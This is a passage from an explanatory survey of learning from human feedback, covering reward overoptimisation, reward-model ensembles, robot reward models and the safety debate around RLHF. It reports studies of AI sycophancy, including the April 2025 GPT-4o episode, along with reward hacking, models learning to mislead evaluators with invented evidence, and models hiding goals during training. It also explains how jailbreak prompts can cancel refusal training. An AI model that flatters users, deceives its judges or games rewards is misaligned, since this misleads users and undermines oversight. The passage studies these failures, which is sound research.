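The version of DeepSeek-R1 trained only on checkable tasks wrote text that was hard to read and switched between languages. For the released model, DeepSeek added supervised training at the start and a final stage of reinforcement learning. That final stage used rule-based rewards for reasoning and, for general requests, reward models trained on preferences.

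### Where comparisons still enter training

Human comparisons can still influence a new model in several ways. Developers can train the model directly on the comparisons with DPO, use them to fit a reward model for open-ended requests, or rely on a judge model that earlier human labels helped shape.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is still in use. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models built mainly for Arabic, describes a final stage of DPO on more than 200,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The pairs cover general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following. The developers credit this stage with better instruction following in both English and Arabic. They also list Meta's Llama 4 and Microsoft's Phi-4 among the models that used DPO.

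In 2017, "human preferences" described both the training method and the source of its data. Preference data may now come from paid labellers, a model's ratings or votes on web pages, and the loss is the same in each case. If a model trained in 2026 went through preference training, readers therefore can't assume that people made the choices.

### Comparisons return to robots

Work on control tasks continued alongside the language models. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tried to get more from each human comparison on simulated robots. Before asking for comparisons, they had the robot seek out unfamiliar situations, so that the first clips showed varied behaviour instead of random twitching. They also stored all past experience and rescored it whenever the reward model changed, much as the 2018 Atari experiments had done. Each new label could then improve what the policy learned from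 old attempts.

PEBBLE still fitted a new reward model for every task. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a single reward model for many robots and tasks. The model starts from a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Given a written instruction and a video, it estimates after each frame how much of the task the robot has completed and whether the robot has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better.

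The training data contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and videos of people. For a successful demonstration, the target for progress rises evenly from 0 to 1, so frame 4 of 8 counts as half done. That rule doesn't work for failures, because a robot that picks up a cup and drops it makes progress and then loses it. Earlier general reward models therefore made little use of failed attempts. A comparison avoids this problem because it requires only that the failure be worse than a success.

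No one made these comparisons by hand. A program built the pairs in three ways:

- It paired a successful attempt at a task with a failed or less complete one.
- It paired videos of two different tasks and gave the instruction for only one of them, so that doing the wrong task well earned nothing.
- It played part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work, and paired this with the original.

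Every video in a pair had eight frames, so the model could not treat length as a sign of quality the way reward models for text had.

To test Robometer, the researchers recorded 976 new attempts at three institutions and measured how well its scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On their scale, 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64. The best competing model, RoboReward, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so more of its lead comes from its larger dataset than from its design.

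Robometer's rewards were also good enough to train real robots. An existing policy for a robot arm succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts at a simple task. After at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning on Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, Robometer's rewards raised success from 20 to 70 per cent, while RoboReward's brought no improvement. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the exact margin between Robometer and RoboReward is uncertain. People still had to put the objects back after each attempt, but they didn't have to judge the attempt.

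Robometer depends on successful demonstrations to mark one end of its scale, so it suits tasks that people can show a robot how to do, such as moving a banana or folding a towel. It helps less with goals that are hard to demonstrate, such as Hopper's backflip.

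## Did the faults of learned rewards persist in large language models?

The learned rewards still used for open-ended writing can go wrong in two ways, both of which reappeared in large language models. The reward model can fail to capture what people want, as in the endless Pong rallies of 2017. It can also correctly learn people's judgements when those judgements are wrong, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

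### Measuring overoptimisation without people

Stiennon and colleagues found that people's opinion of a policy's summaries rises and then falls as the policy optimises a fixed reward model. Tracing that curve precisely would take far more human labels than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. On these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

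They did this both by choosing the best of $n$ answers and by reinforcement learning with PPO. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early rise, and $\beta$ controls the later fall. Both depend on the reward model, and their values differ between the two formulas.

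With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta = 2$, which is 4 nats from the starting model, or about the best of 148 answers. The gold score there is $2 \times (0.8 - 0.4) = 0.8$. Choosing the best of 22,000 answers moves the output to 9 nats, where $d = 3$ and the gold score is 0.6. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.90, where $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \approx 4.5$, or 20 nats. At 100 nats it has dropped to 0.39.

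Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise of the same spread, both normally distributed. Answers that the proxy scores 2 points above average will then be only 1 point above average on the gold score, but the gold score still rises with the proxy's.

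Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the policy could optimise them further before quality fell. More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same 2,000 four times hardly changed the loss, while training on 8,000 different comparisons cut it to 0.655. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

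At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their formula also gives a reason to keep collecting labels. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the example above, two stages instead of one would raise the peak score from 0.90 to about 1.52. This assumes each new reward model starts out as good as the first one did, which the researchers did not test.

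The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows the limits of the gold model in their experiments. Among ten of the policy's answers, a small proxy scored the correct one highest, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The proxy's top choice out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice out of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model gave that answer 0.55, more than it gave "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and they give the robot hand as an example of such a mismatch.

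### Direct training and ensembles

DPO and similar methods, which train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted about twice as closely as a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate, but the win rate still fell with too much optimisation.

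Another remedy is an ensemble of reward models, which the 2017 design included but later projects dropped. If one model wrongly gives a bad answer a high score, the others may not. In experiments with synthetic labels, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined the scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by deducting a penalty when the models disagreed.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models trained on human preference data. Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so each model can have a different zero point. Taking the lowest of five models' scores is meaningful only if those zero points match, so the researchers added a small penalty that pulled the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

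Reward models with almost the same accuracy rewarded different things. Two that had been pretrained separately picked different summaries from the same 16 more than half the time. Averaging five separately pretrained models produced Reddit summaries that beat the supervised model's 90 per cent of the time, against 87.3 per cent for five that shared their pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences made these comparisons, so it probably missed some of the errors the smaller models shared.

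Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared errors. About 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50 per cent of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Averaging could not remove these errors because all five reward models in the ensemble had learned to reward the same features.

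### Agreement as a way to win comparisons

People who judge answers have habits in common too, and an ensemble trained on their choices will learn them. One closely studied habit is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but also from pretraining and supervised examples, so these results alone don't show which caused the sycophancy.

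The researchers therefore looked at the feedback itself. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a formula that predicted people's choices from these features. It was right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

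A modest preference for agreement can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose agreeing answers win 56 per cent of comparisons with otherwise equal answers, a score gap of 0.24. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2.4} \approx 11$. A model that agreed 10 per cent of the time would then agree about 55 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that nothing else separates the answers. In practice, a reward for truthfulness often counteracts the preference for agreement.

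Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer, which persuasively endorsed the misconception, above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored below it 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

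Using the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers made the language model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning with the same reward model, however, the language model repeated users' mistakes more often and more often slanted its feedback towards what the user liked. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational, since it often doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the algorithm.

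### More convincing, but no more correct

Besides agreeing with a judge, a model can win undeserved approval by making wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to do this. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, which evaluators had three minutes to check against the passage. Another wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. In all three experiments, training barely changed how often the model was correct.

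| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's verdicts on such arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its programs were harder to read, and even the wrong ones often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

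In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the question-answering results. The code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens, which left about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable, and it never gave the reward model the passage. The policy often couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could teach the policy little except how to sound convincing.

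Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two experiments, although they noted that about 30 per cent of the programming problems had also been cut short.

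The original experiments are still good evidence that a policy can learn to persuade people when its reward carries little information about correctness, but poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, where developers would try to supply that information. The programming result is further limited because its reward came from a fixed rule meant to imitate human checking. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in a product trained on users' feedback.

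### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see there was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

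The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' clicks had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

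Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, and the standard automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let behavioural problems block a launch even when the figures look good.

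This is the clearest case of feedback making a widely used model more sycophantic, but the diagnosis is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Users' clicks also differ from the comparisons in the InstructGPT work, because a user may be judging praise of their own plan, while a paid labeller judges an answer to somebody else's question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased, so users can't be relied on to mark such answers down.

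### Where does sycophancy come from?

If preference training were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic during that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with a user's stated opinion, and how often its personal advice protected the user's self-image. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

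| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised training | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
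| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Flattering advice increased mostly during supervised training, and the pretrained models were the most likely to give up a correct answer. OLMo 3's largest later increase, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent on opinions, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training.

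Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied sycophantic answers. In two of the three families, supervised and preference data triggered this pattern about equally strongly on average, but there was far more supervised data. They treat this as suggestive evidence of the cause rather than proof.

These results are strong evidence against the common assumption that a sycophantic assistant must have learned the habit from preference training. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the three models are small and learned from preferences with DPO or a related method, without rewards from users' clicks. Earlier human feedback may also have influenced the supervised examples. OpenAI says its own supervised data includes answers written by existing models, and a new model can learn to flatter by imitating an older one that was rewarded for it.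 But such imitation can't easily explain the pretrained models' scores.

Sharma's analysis of people's choices is therefore the most direct evidence about human feedback. It shows that people can be more likely to choose an answer because it agrees with the user, regardless of what the model learned earlier. The sycophancy of finished assistants, including the five that Sharma's team tested, could equally have come from pretraining or supervised examples.

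### When labellers disagree

Labellers sometimes disagree because they want different things, not because any of them has made a mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula treats such a group as a single uncertain person, and optimisation then makes the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the majority is small.

Suppose six labellers in ten like a blunt answer best, a balanced one second and a gentle one least, and the other four have the opposite order. If they compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for the blunt answer, 0 for the balanced one and −0.27 for the gentle one. If the reference model gives all three the same probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes the blunt answer about 93 per cent of the time, the balanced one 6 per cent and the gentle one less than 1 per cent. Four people in ten nearly always get the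 answer they like least, although everyone ranked the balanced one second.

A larger $\beta$ would keep more variety, but it would also weaken the reward's influence where everyone agrees. Another option is to fit a separate reward model to each group and choose the answer whose lowest score is highest. If each group gives its first choice 2 points, its second 1 and its last 0, the balanced answer wins, because its lowest score is 1 and the others' is 0. But developers would need to know who belongs to which group, and comparisons don't put two groups' scores on a common scale. Developers would also need several people's judgements of the same answers, which the InstructGPT team usually didn't collect.

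Bakker and colleagues, whom Sharma and colleagues cite on people's contradictory preferences, instead fine-tuned language models to find agreement among people with different views. This approach suits questions that need a shared answer, such as which public policy to adopt, but is less useful when each user could have the answer they prefer.

For such cases, a developer can let the reward depend on the user. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Adapting to each user works well for preferences about length or tone, where the user is the right judge. For questions of fact, it could make the model more sycophantic, since an answer that suits a user's tastes may also repeat the user's mistakes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general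 effect.

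## Did this work make AI safer, or mainly more useful?

Human feedback made language models more useful, and some AI safety researchers see that as its main problem. They argue that RLHF turned these models into profitable products and so brought dangerous systems closer. The debate took place largely on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing AI safety. Much of it was about an essay by Paul Christiano, whom TIME calls one of the method's principal architects.

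### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) starts from a view he had held since 2015 about the simplest plausible way to make an AI system act as people intend. People, perhaps with help from AI, would judge the system's actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected two serious difficulties. Consequences are hard to evaluate, and a system might behave well during training, then turn on people too quickly for anyone to stop it.

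One remedy he had in mind, iterated amplification, also required learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought such learning was impractical, so weren't interested in its deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to show that the basic method was feasible and to encourage work on fixing it. He had hoped to have a language-model version by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but both took about two and a half times as long as planned.

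Christiano argues that it is hard to interest people in a speculative failure of a method that nobody has built. Building it also shows which predicted failures occur. Debate and recursive reward modelling use many of the same parts. But he rejects the idea that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

In the comments, he said the most compelling objection was that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something better suited to small models in the meantime. He found it compelling because he had expected debate and similar schemes to start working with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

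### How much did it speed things up?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so the increase was only 2 to 5 per cent. Once this was clear, Christiano was willing to accept the figure.

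Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka thought the extra money went more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and he saw some chance that the race would have much larger effects. He also worried that regulation would be harder with two such large companies competing.

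These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which on his figures would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had advanced powerful AI by a few days. Both men presented their numbers as guesses, and none of the numbers is based on a measurement. The two sides disagreed about weeks or months rather than years.

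### Would similar products have appeared anyway?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant anyone could easily try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. Habryka doubted that imitation would have been enough, because he thought it would have been much harder to write suitable examples, especially ones that stopped the chatbot from saying controversial things.

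According to OpenAI, ChatGPT started from a newer model than GPT-3 and also learned to imitate conversations written by trainers. This doesn't fit Habryka's claim that RLHF was roughly the only difference between the two. Models trained on the FLAN and T0 datasets had followed instructions since 2021 without new human comparisons, though less well than InstructGPT. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 shows that a product could do without reinforcement learning, but it still used human feedback, since it learned from answers that labellers rated highly.

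Developers could use text-davinci-002 for months before ChatGPT came out, but it never attracted nearly as many users. That supports Christiano's emphasis on the free and simple interface. But ChatGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-002 was not. Text-davinci-003, a closer relative of ChatGPT, came out only two days before it, so we can't tell how the public would have responded to RLHF without the chat window. One commenter found ChatGPT immediately better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, while another, who used OpenAI's models most days, had seen the big improvement earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002.

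Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer a better test in February 2023, when it became notorious for hostile replies to users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka argued that, if so, the alternative to RLHF was a product nobody could sell. Other commenters replied that Microsoft might simply have done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted text there to provoke it. The episode is weak evidence, because it involves only one product and outsiders could only guess how it was trained. Still, it suggests that average quality is the wrong thing to compare, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, and RLHF may improve those more than it improves the average.

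Habryka also pointed out that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on DeepMind's Sparrow, had also come from OpenAI, where he led the early language work. However, Böhm's group in Darmstadt trained a summariser on a learned reward in 2019, at the same time as OpenAI's first language experiment. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, thinking Schulman wanted to make useful things.

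It seems very likely that, even without learned rewards, companies would soon have sold assistants that follow instructions. It is less certain that one would have behaved well enough for a mass release in 2022.

Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the argument, but the head start that helped safety researchers also helped companies. He argues that he did the work before it mattered much commercially, so the early years were worth more to research than to business. He also argues that holding back useful methods would have led people to underestimate AI and made progress more abrupt once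 they found out.

### Did it hide problems?

John Wentworth made a different objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argued that if this works for AI, humanity probably survives, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where this process fails. One way it can fail is that nobody sees the problem. Wentworth called RLHF a "uniquely terrible strategy" because it trains a model to look good to its judges, which removes the faults they notice and leaves the ones they miss.

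A commenter objected that Wentworth had treated iterative design as either working or failing, when RLHF might fix some problems and hide others. The reply was that customers complain about visible faults and companies fix them without help from safety researchers. Even if RLHF helps, then, one more safety researcher working on it adds little. This argument is more useful for choosing research projects than for judging whether RLHF makes a given model more dangerous.

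Christiano accepts that some outputs look fine but are bad, but he replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with weak judges and have stronger judges check the results. He adds that if RLHF did not exist, developers would have tried many other superficial fixes first.

Later evidence supports part of each view. When Wen's team rewarded models for convincing people under time pressure, evaluators approved many more wrong answers, which is consistent with Wentworth's argument. But the experiment also followed the plan Christiano had described, in which weak judges supply the reward and researchers measure the deception, which they can do only if someone knows the right answers.

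### Faults that better practice could fix

A flaw in the method doesn't show that developing it was a mistake. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post, lists technical gaps and leaves aside whether RLHF research has harmed the world. The fullest list is by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The 32 researchers describe 13 problems as tractable and 10 as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that no longer counts as RLHF. The table gives some examples.

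| Problem | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers have harmful biases | Tractable | Developers can choose and train labellers better |
| Labellers can't see the whole situation | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the policy observes |
| The policy's outputs become less varied | Tractable | Other training objectives can preserve variety |
| People can't judge very difficult tasks | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |
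| A policy can mislead its judges | Fundamental | People remain fallible, and training exploits this |
| Correct rewards can still teach the wrong goal | Fundamental | Real use always differs from training |

The robot hand that seemed to grasp its object belongs in the second row, because a visual aid was enough to show that it wasn't grasping it. A visual aid would not help a judge who could already see everything but didn't understand it.

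Casper and colleagues also count the limited information in each kind of feedback as a fundamental problem. In one example, people always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but overlook its benefits in the rest and value it at 0. A therefore wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score, although B's average value is 4. Ratings would show B's higher average, but people find it harder to rate actions consistently than to compare them.

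The researchers admit that the distinction between their categories is not sharp. Several of the ten fundamental problems would also affect other methods. They say that no AI system can satisfy groups with conflicting values, and their concern that agents will seek power applies to reinforcement learning with any reward. The strongest objections to RLHF in particular are that people can't judge some tasks and that a policy can mislead them.

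They recommend combining RLHF with safety measures that fail in different ways, and ask companies to disclose how they choose labellers, collect feedback and test reward models. Their view of the method's role is close to Christiano's, and they quote his description of it as a "basic solution" that comes before harder problems. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about the paper, is closer to Habryka's view and describes what happened to the method as "capabilities capture".

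### Tasks that people can't judge

Most of the evidence for RLHF comes from tasks that a labeller can judge in minutes. Christiano thinks the arguments that RLHF must fail apply mainly to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond it a system must be before they apply. He considers debate and recursive reward modelling plausible ways to align modestly superhuman systems.

Some failures appear well before tasks exceed human understanding. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another study they cite, people overlooked security flaws introduced by a coding assistant. Results on easy tasks are therefore already a poor guide to some difficult ones.

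Christiano and Casper's group differ mainly on whether help from AI can close the gap. Casper's group argues that it can't be a complete solution, because somebody must first make sure the assistant is aligned. Christiano wants to build up gradually, using assistants that people can still check. OpenAI's 2021 book summaries showed that such help is possible and that it can let errors through, but the models were far too weak to test superhuman judgement.

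By 2025, two laboratories had publicly limited their reliance on human feedback. DeepSeek could replace learned rewards on reasoning tasks with a check of the model's answers, because the correct answers were known. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI decided to let concerns about behaviour override good user ratings, but this still relies on expert testers to recognise faults that ordinary users miss.

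### Changed aims or changed outputs?

A model might answer well because it aims to do what people want, or because it has learned what earns approval. A labeller who sees only the answers can't tell which. Christiano fears that a model trained for high reward might eventually disempower people to secure that reward. A model with some other ambitious goal might also behave well during training because doing so serves its goal, and training would then reinforce the good behaviour without changing the goal. He considers the likelihood of this an open empirical question, and thinks existing arguments make it plausible but can't justify 90 per cent confidence in it.

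Some commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought a purely pretrained model was safer than one trained with RLHF. They argued that a pretrained model is only predicting text, even when it writes the words of a deceptive character, while RLHF could make the model itself pursue a goal. Christiano replied that most of the differences they described came from supervised fine-tuning, and that he could not see how predicting human demonstrators instead of internet text made a model less safe. He called parts of the argument "magical thinking". For both kinds of model, knowing the training objective isn't enough to know what the model is trying to do.

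The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty describes a change in outputs only. It gives the odds between two answers as

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\rho(y_1 \mid x)}{\rho(y_2 \mid x)}\,e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

If a refusal scores 1 point higher than a harmful answer and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of refusing by about 22,000. But the harmful answer keeps some probability. If a user finds a wording that multiplies the reference model's odds of giving that answer by 22,000, and the scores stay the same, the wording cancels the effect of training. Real policies only approximate this formula, but Casper and colleagues point out that users have often found prompts that get past the usual limits of models trained with RLHF.

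InstructGPT produced toxic text when asked to, which is also consistent with training having changed only its outputs. But OpenAI had not trained it to refuse, so this is weak evidence about later assistants. Successful attacks don't settle whether training changed more than outputs either, because a person with good intentions can also be tricked.

To learn more, Christiano suggests creating small examples of the dangerous behaviour, such as a model that cooperates until it can seize its own reward. A commenter on his essay objected that a realistic example would need many of the same abilities as the dangerous system, so building it would also advance capabilities.
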